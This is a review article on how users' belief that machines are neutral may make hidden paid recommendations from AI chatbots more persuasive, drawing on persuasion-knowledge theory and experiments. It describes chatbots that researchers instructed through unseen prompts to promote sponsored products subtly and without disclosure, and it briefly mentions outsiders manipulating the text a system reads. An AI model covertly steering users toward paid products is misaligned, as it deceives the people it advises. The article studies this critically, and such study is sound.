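# Perceived machine neutrality and commercial persuasion by AI

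## The claim and the ideas behind it

Perceived neutrality is a user's belief that an AI system has no stake in what it recommends. This belief matters commercially now that AI chatbots carry advertising. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a diet and exercise plan, and the reply includes meals, a weekly workout schedule and a suggestion to count calories with a particular app. The app's maker has paid for that suggestion, but nothing in the reply reveals the payment.

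The case comes from an experiment described in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its responses* (Tang and Shin, 2026), in which a chatbot built at the University of Michigan recommended a calorie-tracking app as if the advice were unbiased. No app maker had paid for the recommendation. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, simulated the sponsorship and drew products at random from lists that matched the topic of the conversation. Microsoft began to run paid advertisements in Bing Chat, now called Copilot, in 2023, and Google and OpenAI have since experimented with advertisements in their own chatbots.

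The claim that perceived neutrality makes paid advice more persuasive has five links:

1. The user thinks that machines are unbiased.
2. The user's suspicion therefore stays low.
3. Paid content arrives in the same voice as the advice.
4. The user's choice shifts towards the sponsored product.
5. The user does not notice the influence.

The chain starts with the machine heuristic, researchers' term for the mental shortcut of assuming that a machine is more objective, accurate or trustworthy than a person. Each step in the chain can happen without the others. A user who distrusts chatbots may still miss the advertisement because it looks like the rest of the plan. Another user may choose the app because the chatbot gave good reasons for it, and would have done the same had a human dietitian given those reasons, so a belief in neutral machines played no part in the choice. If an experiment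 finds a shift in choices, either the belief or the argument could therefore have produced it.

### How a hidden instruction shapes an answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. When a user sends a question, the model uses the whole conversation so far to compute which words are likely to follow. It adds one of them to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Developers also train the model on people's feedback, which makes helpful answers more likely.

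The operator, the company that runs the AI system, usually places instructions before the user's question in the text that the model processes, and the user does not see them. Operators use these instructions for ordinary purposes, such as setting a polite tone or keeping a customer-service chatbot on topic, and they can also use them to sell.

In the Michigan experiment, Tang and colleagues gave the ad-free chatbot a one-line instruction to be a helpful assistant. They told the advertising chatbot to appeal to the user and to "subtly and smoothly mention" a named product "in a positive light" when the topic allowed. They also told it to add the product's web link whenever possible and to tailor the reply to the user when promoting the product. The instruction included a profile of the user, with details such as age, occupation, interests and personality that the model had inferred from earlier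 messages. The model processed the user's request and the advertising instruction together, so when a user asked for a diet plan and the instruction was to promote a calorie app, it wrote a diet plan that included the app.

The operator's instruction makes some words more likely than others, which is enough to promote a sale even if the model doesn't want one. A user who thinks that a machine has no motives may be right about the machine, but the operator has motives and wrote part of the text that the model used to generate the answer.

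### Sponsored content and native advertising

Sponsored content is anything that a company shows or recommends because someone paid for it or gains from it. This covers both the app maker's payment and a company whose chatbot favours the company's own products, where no money passes between firms. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, separate the two because paid advertising calls for disclosure, while a platform that favours itself calls for competition law. They add a third case, in which an outsider, without the platform's agreement, manipulates the prompts, documents or product descriptions that the system reads. This is a problem for the platform's security staff. The user may see the same recommendation in all three cases.

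Native advertising is older than chatbots. It is advertising that takes the form of the editorial or informational content around it. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, issued a policy statement on the practice and a guide for businesses (FTC, 2015). In one of the guide's examples, an invented shoe company advertises in an online fitness magazine with an article about mistakes that runners make. Among ordinary training tips, the article recommends the company's shoes for preventing injuries, and readers are likely to take this for a journalist's independent view. In another example, a paint manufacturer pays a home-improvement show, and the show's expert builder recommends the manufacturer's wood stain in a video on building a deck.

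The calorie app fits the definition closely. The content around it is advice, and the advertisement takes the form of advice.

The FTC treats a misleading format as deceptive even when every statement about the product is true, because people who know that something is an advertisement may choose not to read it or may give its claims less weight. The agency does not object to every hidden payment. Characters in a video game may wear a sponsor's sunglasses without disclosure, because the game makes no factual claims about the sunglasses and players are unlikely to care why they appear. A paid recommendation inside a diet plan is different because the user asked for advice and may well act on it.

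### The persuasion knowledge model

The idea that people are less suspicious of sources that seem neutral rests on an older theory from consumer research. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, objected that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuasion. People learn what sellers want and how sellers try to get it, and they use this "persuasion knowledge" to recognise, resist and otherwise cope with later attempts. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe its two components as familiarity with common marketing tactics and assumptions about what marketers hope to accomplish with them.

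The model's main mechanism is a change of meaning. Once a person recognises a tactic, they interpret the same content differently and may discount it. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* (Gurney, Loewenstein and Chater, 2024) illustrates this with a restaurant listing that lacks a hygiene grade. Readers who have never thought about why a business might omit a grade assume an oversight or a technical fault, while those who have thought about it suspect that the restaurant is hiding something. Similarly, "track your calories with this app" reads as help until the user learns of the payment, and then as a sales pitch.

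Friestad and Wright's model also separates what a person believes about an influence attempt from the claims in the message. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) applies this distinction to AI advice. A user can doubt a chatbot's motive for recommending an app and still accept that the app counts calories accurately. People tend to examine the claims more closely when they doubt the motive, and they are more likely to do so when the commercial motive is easy to see.

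*This is Advertising! Effects of Disclosing Television Brand Placement on Adolescents* states that people use persuasion knowledge only when they recognise a persuasion attempt, and that placing a brand within a television programme hides the attempt. A paid suggestion from a chatbot could go unrecognised for two reasons. First, it looks like ordinary advice, just as any native advertisement looks like ordinary content. Second, the user may believe that the source has nothing to gain, and so see no reason to look for a persuasion attempt. The claim about machine neutrality holds only if this belief makes recognition less likely than the form of the suggestion does on its own.

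Recognition does not always lead to resistance, however. Researchers distinguish conceptual persuasion knowledge, which is understanding that something is an advertisement, from attitudinal persuasion knowledge, which is distrusting or disliking it. *How Age and Disclosures of Sponsored Influencer Videos Affect Adolescents’ Knowledge* treats understanding as something that can trigger distrust, so some people may recognize an advertisement and not mind it. *Beyond Skepticism* goes further, arguing that drawing on persuasion knowledge can make a seller more credible. A shopper who knows how sellers behave can also tell when one is being straightforward. Gurney and colleagues likewise say that one way of coping in the model is to be open to a business that seems to be serving the customer's goals.

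Gurney and colleagues argue that conversation, even with a machine, engages the skills people use to judge one another's intentions. That should make chatbot users more suspicious, which would count against the chain. But their argument is about information the other party withholds, and a full, fluent diet plan that includes a paid suggestion has no obvious gap to make the user suspicious.

Knowing that they are talking to a machine does not necessarily put people on their guard. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, make this point about chatbots that argue for political policies. An AI label tells people that a message comes from an AI system, but not what the system is trying to do. A sponsorship label addresses the motive by telling them that someone has paid for an item or message. If people think of machines as neutral, an AI label might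 conceivably lower their guard.

### Why an AI answer differs from a search page

Paid results on a search page are distinct items, and removing them leaves the other results unchanged. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) notes that readers can scroll past them, install an ad blocker or learn to recognise paid positions. Many people still struggle to tell paid results from the others, but there is a boundary between them. In a chatbot's answer "this boundary dissolves", because the model that answers the question also selects the products and decides how to describe them. The advertising then works through the user's trust in the answer.

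Advertising of this kind cannot be separated from the answer. Tang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for general travel suggestions and receives a detailed itinerary for Japan because a Japanese travel organisation is the sponsor. The itinerary is itself the advertisement, so the user cannot scroll past it or remove it with an ad blocker without losing the answer. The user also cannot see which other countries the chatbot would otherwise have suggested.

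A chatbot can also show advertising that is separable from its answers, and the large companies have so far documented mostly this kind. As of May 2026, according to Qiu and Mei, ChatGPT and Copilot placed advertisements separately below the answer. Google placed them above or below its AI-written search summaries and, in some markets, within them. The technology makes advertising like that in the Japan itinerary easy, but the big chatbots do not openly sell it.

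An AI system can promote a sponsored item through placement or active persuasion. Placement means showing the item in a better position without arguing for it, much as a shop puts a product on a good shelf. Active persuasion means that the system argues for the item in its own words, as a salesperson would, although the user may take it for a neutral adviser. Salvi and colleagues built both into a chatbot that helped people choose a book. For placement, the sponsored books came first in a row that the user could swipe through, with their original descriptions. For active persuasion, the row stayed the same, and the researchers instructed the model to nudge the user towards the sponsored books.

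Measuring the influence of either requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. Qiu and Mei write this as a difference between two probabilities:

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is the promoted product, u is the user's preferences, and c is the situation, such as the question and the conversation so far. π is the commercial intervention, for instance a hidden instruction, and ∅ means no intervention. "Do" means that someone sets the intervention deliberately, as an experimenter would. P is the probability that the system recommends the product or that the user selects it. If the chatbot would put the calorie app in 30 of every 100 diet plans without payment and in 90 with payment, the influence is 60 percentage points.

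A single reply can't reveal this difference, because the chatbot might have named the same app anyway. Researchers estimate it with a randomised experiment, which assigns people to different versions of the chatbot by chance so that the groups are otherwise alike on average. The more careful studies are also preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their predictions and planned analysis before collecting the data, so they could not choose a more favourable analysis afterwards. Comparing a chatbot that promotes the app with one that does not measures the combined effect of what the chatbot says and what people believe about it. To isolate the effect of perceived neutrality, researchers have to keep the words the same and change only what people believe about their source. For instance, they can give two groups the same recommendation and tell one group that a person wrote it.

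## The belief that machines are unbiased

Early evidence for the machine heuristic came from an experiment in which Sundar and Nass gave people identical online news stories but told them that news editors, other users, the computer or the participants themselves had chosen the stories. People rated the stories higher when they thought the computer, rather than editors, had chosen them. Sundar (2008), in *The MAIN Model*, suggested that this was because people assume that if a machine chose a story, it "must be objective in its selection and free from ideological bias".

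Sundar called this explanation only probable. The participants may have thought that a computer was good at finding news, rather than that it was neutral. They also liked the stories best when they believed that other users had chosen them, though few people would call a crowd of readers neutral. Sundar attributed that result to the bandwagon heuristic, the assumption that a story is probably good if others think it is.

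### How a cue becomes a judgement

The MAIN model describes how a device's features, apart from the content it shows, affect what people believe. The letters stand for modality (text, sound or video), agency (who or what seems to be the source), interactivity and navigability. Sundar calls these affordances, capabilities that let people do something. An affordance supplies a cue that triggers a rule of thumb the person already knows, and the person uses that rule to judge credibility. For example, when a shopping site offers a live chat with a customer-service agent, a visitor may apply the rule that good service means good information and trust the site more. The machine heuristic comes under agency. An interface that looks like a machine reminds people of their beliefs about machines.

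A rule of thumb affects a decision only if the person has the cue in mind at the time, the rule comes to mind easily, and the rule is relevant to the decision. Someone choosing a calorie app would have to be aware that the advice comes from a machine, easily recall the belief that machines are objective, and think objectivity matters when choosing an app. In Sundar's account, people often apply such rules without knowing it and can say only that the message feels credible. Researchers therefore can't reliably tell whether someone used the machine heuristic by asking why that person trusted the advice.

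The model gives no clear prediction for today's chatbots. Sundar expected a human-like interface to weaken the machine heuristic, because people would respond to it as a social being and assume it was less objective. He thought this sense of company might make emotional content more credible, while a machine-like appearance would help with tasks such as selecting news. Modern chatbots provide both kinds of cue, because they are openly machines but converse like people.

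Sundar and Kim (2019), in *Machine Heuristic*, tested the idea on a decision with more at stake than a news story. They asked 160 people to find and buy a plane ticket with help from a chat agent, either human or machine. After returning the flight information, the agent asked for credit card details, and participants reported whether they intended to provide them. Participants also responded to five statements about interacting with machines, which measured how strongly they already held the belief.

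Overall, people were more willing to give their card details to the machine than to the human. The difference came from those who already believed that machines are superior. They were more willing than the others to disclose to a machine, but no more willing to disclose to a human. For people without that belief, the kind of agent made no difference.

The pattern fits the model well, since the cue affected only people who held the belief it was meant to trigger. But Sundar and Kim measured the belief rather than assigning it, so people who held it may have differed from the rest in other ways. The belief was also about security, that private information is safer with a machine than with a person. A traveller could trust a machine with a card number and still suspect that an airline had paid to appear first in the list.

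In Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*, Sundar warned that although machines might have no ulterior motives, the people who develop and run them could exploit users' trust in the machines. He had phishing scams in mind, in which criminals pose as trustworthy sources to obtain passwords and card numbers. An operator that hides sponsorship in a chatbot's answers could benefit from the same trust.

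### What the measures cover

Calling a machine "unbiased" can mean that it has no political leaning, does not discriminate between groups of people, makes few errors, or has no stake in what it recommends. Only the last is perceived neutrality in the commercial sense. A person who thinks a chatbot is accurate has no particular reason to rule out a paid recommendation, just as a patient can think a doctor is highly skilled and still wonder who paid for the doctor's conference trip.

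Researchers have usually measured a mixture of these beliefs. In *Are you aware of what you are watching?*, Oh and Park (2022) used three statements from earlier work on the machine heuristic: that machines are more objective than humans when performing a task, that machines make better decisions about ethics, and that a machine's decision does not harm others. The first comes closest to neutrality. People's answers to the three statements were not very consistent. Cronbach's alpha, which rises towards 1 as answers become more consistent, was 0.56, and researchers generally look for at least 0.7. Someone who agreed with one statement could easily reject another, so an overall score is hard to interpret.

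Yang and Sundar (2024), in *Machine heuristic*, built a more careful measure from three surveys. They wrote possible items based on their own definition of the concept and on 270 people's answers to open-ended questions. They then gave the items to 448 people and used exploratory factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which questions people tend to answer alike. Finally, they gave the items to another 411 people and used confirmatory factor analysis to check that the same groupings appeared. This left seven items that measure how strongly a person holds the machine heuristic.

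Yang and Sundar also identified six groups of words that people use to describe machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. They treat these as formative indicators, which help make up the belief, whereas the seven items reflect how strongly a person holds it. People can therefore hold a similar overall belief for different reasons. One person may rely on machines because they seem expert and efficient, and another because they seem fair.

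"Expert" and "efficient" concern competence. Only "fair" clearly concerns neutrality among the six adjectives, and it fits hidden sponsorship loosely, because a chatbot that recommended the same sponsored app to everyone would treat its users equally while favouring the app's maker. "Rigid" is ambiguous, since a user may think that a machine with fixed rules cannot be bribed, or that it cannot understand an unusual case. "Complex" and "superfluous" have little to do with who gains from a recommendation. A high score on the seven items is therefore weak evidence that a person thinks a chatbot's recommendations are free of commercial influence.

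Interviews show how easily people confuse the belief that machines are unbiased with the belief that they are accurate. In *When the source is a bot*, Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari (2026) watched 30 adults aged 18 to 39 use Bing Chat and Google Search to research everyday questions involving science, then interviewed them. Many relied on a machine heuristic with the chatbot, but their assumption was that its answers were correct. The data are from the summer of 2023, when few people in the country had used such a system more than once, so some of this confidence may have come from unfamiliarity.

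### Who thinks well of machines

People also hold unflattering beliefs about machines. In *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, Molina and Sundar (2022) distinguish a positive machine heuristic, the belief that machines are more accurate and precise than humans, from a negative one, the belief that machines cannot make nuanced, subjective judgements. Sundar said in a Penn State article that telling users a chatbot is a machine may make them think of accuracy and precision, but also of something "cold and unyielding".

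According to Penn State's *People who distrust fellow humans show greater trust in artificial intelligence*, Molina and Sundar told 676 people in the United States that they were helping to test a new content moderation system. Each participant read definitions of hate speech and suicidal ideation and saw a social media post that the system had either flagged or left alone. The researchers attributed the decision to an AI, a human or both, and afterwards asked participants about their trust in AI, their politics, their experience with technology and their tendency to distrust others.

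People who distrusted other people trusted AI moderation more. Sundar attributed this to a belief that machines are accurate, objective and free from ideological bias. Conservatives also trusted AI moderation more, which he and Molina thought might come from distrust of mainstream media and social media companies. Experienced users of information technology trusted it less because they believed machines miss the nuances of human language.

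This kind of trust is comparative. Someone who thinks human moderators are biased may prefer a machine without thinking highly of machines. Similarly, a shopper who expects shop assistants to push whatever earns them a commission might welcome a chatbot mainly because it isn't a shop assistant. But Molina and Sundar did not study shopping, and someone that suspicious might also distrust the company behind the chatbot.

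Positive and negative beliefs about AI can cancel out in an average, so a study can find no difference in trust between an AI and a human source even when many people believe that AI is objective. Liao, Sundar and colleagues showed 291 people in the United States headlines in simulated social media posts, labelled as checked by an AI or by human fact-checkers. Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* reports that participants trusted the two about equally. They assumed that the AI was objective and accurate but also distrusted it for lacking human judgement. Liao suggested that this helps explain why studies that ask only which source people trust more have produced inconsistent results.

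### When people take a machine's advice

Early studies conflicted on the separate question of whether people act on advice from machines. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) introduced the term "algorithm aversion" for cases in which people trust a computer less than would be rational. Logg and colleagues (2019) described the opposite, "algorithm appreciation". In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) interpret the two as findings about different circumstances. Their own experiments show that one circumstance that matters is whether people learn that the machine was wrong.

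Participants in one study answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser, who argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a reliably accurate chatbot 67% of the time and a reliably wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the wrong chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%. People tended to rely heavily on the chatbot from the start, and relied on it less only when they saw evidence of its mistakes.

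In a further experiment, participants followed chatbots 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. The gap may reflect better arguments from the chatbots rather than algorithm appreciation, because the human advisers were other participants who wrote their own messages. The result on feedback is easier to apply to advertising. Someone who follows a paid suggestion for a calorie app seldom finds out whether another app would have suited them better, so they get little of the feedback that made Jones and colleagues' participants more careful.

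Trust in AI recommendations also depends on the kind of product. Longoni and Cian's *When Consumers Trust AI Recommendations—or Resist Them* describes experiments with more than 3,000 participants on what they call the word-of-machine effect, which is people's belief that AI gives better advice than humans on practical qualities and worse advice on sensory ones. More participants took the AI's recommendation when told to choose a product only for its practical features, and more took the human's when told to think only about the experience of using it.

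In one experiment, participants ate a piece of chocolate cake and learned that either an AI or a human chocolatier had selected its ingredients. The cakes were identical, but people rated the AI's cake as healthier and less tasty. In another, people imagined buying a winter coat. The more weight they gave to practical features such as breathability, the more they preferred help from an AI.

On this evidence, people would welcome a chatbot's advice on a calorie app, which they use for a practical purpose, but not on a perfume. Longoni and Cian found two exceptions. People who wanted a recommendation matched to their unique preferences resisted AI for both kinds of product, and an AI that assisted a human adviser did as well as a human alone, even for sensory goods. This work predates ChatGPT, and today's chatbots routinely tailor their answers, so the first exception may have weakened. The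 word-of-machine effect comes from a belief about what machines are good at, so it could make a sponsored recommendation more persuasive even to people who know that someone paid for it.

### Does calling a source AI make it seem more neutral?

If people generally think machines are neutral, they should see a message as less biased when told it came from an AI. Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) tested this with news in *Normalizing AI*. They showed 233 people an accurate or inaccurate tweet in the profile of either a human journalist or an AI news bot. Participants rated the source's credibility, objectivity, bias and accuracy, and the researchers measured how strongly each participant held the machine heuristic.

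People who believed more strongly that machines are unbiased saw less bias and more objectivity. Naming the source as AI made no significant difference in the sample as a whole. Only people who held the belief strongly rated the bot and the journalist differently, and the researchers found this in an unplanned analysis. They call the overall result the "evanishing effect", meaning that people recognise whether a source is human or AI, but this no longer consistently changes their evaluations.

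The result resembles that of the flight-booking experiment, where the machine agent also made a difference only to people who believed machines are unbiased. Two studies with 160 and 233 people are modest evidence, but they suggest that if perceived neutrality makes paid advice more persuasive, the effect is likely to be concentrated among people who hold this belief. A study that reports only the average effect could miss it.

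Other recent experiments have found that an AI source seems less neutral than a human one. Researchers in Germany ran two preregistered experiments in which people read a conversation about nanoparticles in sunscreen. In the second, run in February 2024 with 1,059 people, the same information came from either a chatbot or a human scientist. Participants rated the scientist as more objective, although the researchers had expected the opposite because people might suspect a scientist of personal bias. Participants also found the scientist more trustworthy (5.64 on a seven-point scale, against 5.11 for the chatbot), and the difference in perceived objectivity accounted for much of that gap.

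The study also varied the format. Half the participants saw the text unfold gradually like a live chat, and half saw it all at once under headings. People found the chat more objective, whether the source was the chatbot or the scientist. The MAIN model implies the opposite, since a chat format should seem more human and therefore less objective. The researchers speculate that a quick reply seems to leave less time for crafting something misleading. If so, ordinary conversation may make a chatbot seem objective for reasons unrelated to its being a machine.

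The first of the German experiments, with 508 people in October 2023, tested whether a disclaimer would reduce confidence in the chatbot. Half the participants read a notice that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its answers might have quality problems. The notice had no significant effect on how trustworthy the chatbot seemed or how credible its information was. It lowered perceived objectivity slightly, but by less than the minimum the researchers had set in advance for a meaningful effect. More than half the participants failed a question about whether they had seen such a notice, but excluding them did not change the results. Because the notice concerned data quality and not payment, the experiment shows only that a general warning does little to change how objective a chatbot seems.

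Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, compared AI and human labels in live conversations. People who believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 debated it with a chatbot. The researchers told some of them that it was an AI and others that it was a person, such as a journalist or a communication student, but gave the chatbot the same instructions in both cases. Those who thought they were talking to an AI found their partner less neutral, a medium-sized difference of about half a standard deviation.

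Among people who knew the chatbot was an AI, those who held the machine heuristic more strongly also found it more neutral, as the theory requires. The correlation was 0.51, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Ballot and colleagues measured the belief after the debate, so a pleasant conversation may have improved people's opinion of machines, rather than their opinion of machines making the chatbot seem neutral. But the belief was not common or strong enough to make the AI seem more neutral than a person on average.

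Ballot and colleagues suggest that disappointing experiences with chatbots and negative news coverage have made people warier since the release of ChatGPT. They also question whether the machine heuristic applies to chatbots in its original form, since the early work concerned systems that selected news. Both ideas are plausible, but it also matters whom the AI is compared with. A salesperson has an obvious reason to mislead people, unlike a scientist or a student talking about health, so an AI might seem neutral by comparison even to people who don't particularly trust machines.

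### What people say in surveys

Survey results are mixed, partly because the questions cover different kinds of bias. MediaPost's *Consumers Turn To AI For Advice, Less For Management* reports a survey in the United Kingdom and the United States that asked one of the more direct questions. Of the respondents, 46% believed that AI services provide unbiased and objective information, while about a quarter took the opposing view.

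Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that in a 2025 survey across many countries, 54% of people trusted AI not to discriminate or show bias, while 45% trusted other people not to. This gap is consistent with the belief that machines are fairer than people. Trust in AI's impartiality varies by country, however, and Ipsos' *The British reserve* puts it at only 38% in Britain in 2026.

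Answers look very different when the question mentions advertisers. SearchTides (2026), a marketing firm, asked 1,001 people in the United States whether Google's AI favours advertisers and big brands, and only 10% called it neutral. The firm's press release is weak evidence, because the other 90% chose among several versions of "yes", which may have encouraged that answer, and because Google is well known for selling advertising. Still, the result shows that people can readily imagine a commercial motive behind an AI system once someone raises the possibility. A user who asks a chatbot for a diet plan usually gets no such reminder. The suspicion also had little effect on behaviour, since 73% of the same respondents preferred Google to ChatGPT for everyday searches.

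In a February 2026 Ipsos survey, reported in Search Engine Journal's *Trust In AI Search Could Drop With Ads, Survey Shows*, 63% of US adults said that ads in AI search results would make them trust those results less. Respondents were predicting how they would react to ads they knew were there.

The people who rely on chatbots are also only part of the general public. Pew Research Center (2026) found that more US adults expect AI to have a negative effect on them and on society than a positive one, while 42% use chatbots to search for information. In October 2025 the Center for News, Technology & Innovation interviewed more than 50 people in the United States and India who regularly use AI chatbots or products and follow the news. According to the Media Research Center (2026), an American campaign group that accuses AI companies of political bias, these users routinely expressed confidence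 that the answers were unbiased, though they acknowledged other problems with the technology.

In the German sunscreen experiments, too, more frequent chatbot users rated the chatbot as more objective. Frequent use may lead people to see chatbots as objective, or people who already see them that way may use them more. Either way, polls of the whole population probably understate how common this belief is among frequent users, who are the most likely to see advertising in a chatbot's answers.

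## Why people suspect an AI seller less than a human one

When someone recommends a product, a careful listener asks what that person stands to gain. A shop assistant who praises an expensive pair of running shoes may be on commission, and a customer who thinks of this gives the praise less weight. But a chatbot earns no wages and keeps no share of the sale, so the same customer may see no reason for it to mislead and take its recommendation at face value.

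A simple calculation shows how much the judgement about motive can matter. Suppose that a calorie app is the best choice for one user in four. An unpaid adviser recommends it only to those users, while a paid adviser recommends it to everyone. A user hears the recommendation and thinks there is a 10% chance that the adviser is paid. The probability that the app really is the best choice for this user is then:

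0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.10) ≈ 77%

The 0.25 stands for users whom the app suits best, who would hear the recommendation whether or not the adviser was paid. The 0.75 × 0.10 stands for users who would be better off with another app and hear about this one only because of the payment. If the user thinks the chance of payment is 60% rather than 10%, the chance that the app suits them best falls to about 36%, even though the adviser says the same thing.

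How far a recommendation can be trusted depends on whether payment changed it, not on who wants the money. Customers are therefore wrong to infer from a machine's lack of motive that nobody paid for its recommendation. Judging a pitch by the motives of whoever makes it works better with human sellers, because the person speaking usually gains from the sale, whereas a company gains when a chatbot makes the pitch.

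People do not consider a seller's motives every time they hear a recommendation. *Is voice really persuasive?* (Ischen, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) draws on earlier work by Campbell and Kirmani, who found that people use their persuasion knowledge when an ulterior motive comes easily to mind. People who are mentally busy are less likely to use it. A user who believes that machines want nothing might therefore consider a chatbot's motives and dismiss them, or never think about motives at all.

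### Adviser, seller and author

An AI system can play different roles in selling, and the question of its motive changes with the role. A chatbot that writes a diet plan is an adviser, and the user does not expect a sales pitch from it. An assistant on a shop's website is openly a seller. AI can also write an advertisement that a brand publishes under its own name.

When AI only creates an advertisement, readers already know that it is an advertisement and whose product it promotes, so a belief that machines are neutral does little to hide the sales motive. Bui (2025), in *Examining the effect of AI advertising involvement disclosure on advertising value*, showed 358 people an advertisement for SwiftStride, an invented brand of trainers, with text by ChatGPT and a picture by the image generator Stable Diffusion. Participants who were told that AI had created the advertisement rated it as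 less valuable and were less inclined to buy the trainers than those who were not told. Bui traced the drop to lower credibility and found that it was smaller among people with a favourable attitude to AI.

The machine heuristic may still play some part in how people judge advertising created by AI. Bui reports that Wu and Wen (2021) identified perceived objectivity, the machine heuristic and eeriness as influences on how much people appreciate it. Presumably the first two increase appreciation, while eeriness reduces it. Bui also cites work in which using AI to place advertisements did more for word of mouth than using it to create them. People may be more comfortable with a machine that selects than with one that writes, which would favour an AI adviser. But none of this research tests whether people overlook a payment because a machine made the recommendation.

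### Sales talk from a machine

Most of the direct evidence on suspicion comes from declared sellers. Studies generally find that consumers respond better to human sales assistants than to AI ones, but *Something Smells Fishy* (Hwang, Lee and Yoon, 2025) found an exception across five experiments. When the attempt to persuade was evident, people considered an AI assistant's messages more credible than a human assistant's. The researchers attribute the difference to a common belief that AI assistants are less likely to have hidden motives, which makes people less suspicious.

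The gap shrank when Hwang and colleagues associated the AI assistant with company-specific information, which prompted people to think about the company and what it might be hiding. So people can reason about the operator, but they may need a reminder that it exists. The survey respondents who readily suspected Google's AI of favouring advertisers had such a reminder in the question itself.

*Can AI be suspicious?* (2022), a doctoral thesis from the South Korean university KAIST supervised by Yoon, reports a similar pattern. An AI assistant's message was more credible than a human's when the sales situation was highly suspicious, but less credible when it gave little cause for suspicion. A customised AI lost credibility because people treated it as a proxy for the firm. Human assistants could reduce suspicion by phrasing their recommendations in more complex sentences, so the gap between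 AI and human sellers depends partly on how the human sells.

These results suggest that a general-purpose chatbot is well placed to avoid suspicion. A shop's own assistant usually carries the shop's name, whereas ChatGPT is branded as OpenAI's. A user who reads its diet plan sees nothing to remind them of the maker of a calorie app.

*AI vs. Human Streamers* (2026) examines how the motives people infer in a seller affect their intention to buy. It looks at live-stream shopping, a format popular in China in which a presenter demonstrates products on video and viewers can buy them during the broadcast. Researchers at Hohai University showed 200 people a 30-second clip selling a water cup from an invented brand. One version featured a real presenter from the shopping platform Taobao Live, and the other a digital avatar of the same person with an AI-generated voice. The script, speed of delivery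 and background were the same. Some clips also showed a 3-yuan discount coupon and a countdown timer to pressure viewers.

Participants used seven-point scales to rate how far the presenter was trying to sell to them, how sceptical they felt and whether they would buy the cup. The human presenter scored 0.79 points higher than the avatar on perceived persuasive intent. Each additional point of perceived intent went with 0.40 points more suspicion, and each point of suspicion with 0.55 points less purchase intention. Multiplying the three gives the indirect effect, the influence that runs along this particular path:

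0.79 × 0.40 × (−0.55) ≈ −0.17

By this route, the human presenter lowered purchase intention by about a sixth of a point compared with the avatar, averaged across the two sales styles. The effect was −0.32 with the coupon and timer but only −0.03 without them, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

One of the three statements on the scale for persuasive intent was that the broadcast was "essentially a commercial", which was true of every version. People agreed less with such statements when an avatar presented the cup, so they had misjudged the purpose of the broadcast as well as the character of the presenter.

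In a second experiment, also with 200 people, the researchers varied who ran the account. They introduced the independent account's presenter as working for an agency that dealt with several brands and receiving commission on sales, and the official account's presenter as the brand's employee. The indirect effect was −0.61 for the independent account and −0.11, again indistinguishable from zero, for the official one. The AI presenter had its clearest advantage when participants had just read about the commission, even though the agency behind an avatar still benefits from it.

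Both this experiment and the work of Hwang and colleagues found that the AI's advantage fades when people can see that a company is involved. Hwang and colleagues think that company information makes people more suspicious of the AI, while the Hohai researchers think that an official account makes people less suspicious of the human, because they see the pitch as part of an employee's ordinary job. A sponsorship label naming the company behind a chatbot's suggestion should put users on their guard if Hwang and colleagues are right, but it might make the suggestion seem routine if the Hohai researchers are right.

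In the live-stream study, the researchers assigned the presenter at random but only measured perceived intent and suspicion, so the later steps in the calculation are correlations. People who already disliked the cup may have become more suspicious of whoever was selling it. Many participants also seem to have been unsure whether the avatar was an AI, since those who saw it gave an average answer of 3.52 on a scale from 1 (definitely an AI) to 7 (definitely a human). A more obvious machine might produce a larger effect. But the researchers acknowledge that AI presenters may benefit from novelty, and that experienced users may see less difference between them and human presenters.

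For hidden sponsorship, the most important result may be that there was no effect without sales pressure. A diet plan that mentions a calorie app doesn't pressure readers with a countdown timer, and they might not suspect a human dietitian who wrote the same plan. If so, believing that machines are neutral would remove little suspicion. The belief could matter more when an answer begins to look like a sales pitch, for instance if the chatbot keeps returning to one app or adds a link that nobody asked for. A user might attribute this to how the machine works, but would question the same behaviour from a dietitian.

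### Accepting a bad offer

An AI's apparent lack of motive also affects how people respond to prices and other terms. *Bad News?* (Garvey, Kim and Duhachek, 2023) compared reactions to offers from AI and human agents. People were more likely to buy, and were more satisfied, when a worse-than-expected offer came from an AI, but they responded more favourably to a human when the offer was better than expected.

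Garvey and colleagues give the example of a passenger who takes an Uber into town and finds that the return trip costs three times as much. If a person set that fare, the passenger may think the person greedy and refuse to pay. An AI seems to have weaker intentions, good or bad, so the passenger resents its high fare less and is also less grateful for an unexpectedly low one. The researchers therefore advise companies to let an AI deliver bad news, such as high prices, cancellations and product defects, and to leave good news to people.

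Garvey and his colleagues also ask whether it is ethical to use AI to get around customers' resistance to poor offers. Garvey told the University of Kentucky that the project began with the question of whether people have a "blind spot" when they negotiate with a machine, and whether this leaves them open to exploitation. In an interview with WXYZ, a Detroit television station, he explained people's reaction by saying, "The A.I. is impartial." This fits his findings about how customers see the machine. But Uber uses its pricing system to estimate how demand responds to price, and the company benefits from a higher fare, so the system may serve the company's side of the bargain even though it has no ill will toward the passenger.

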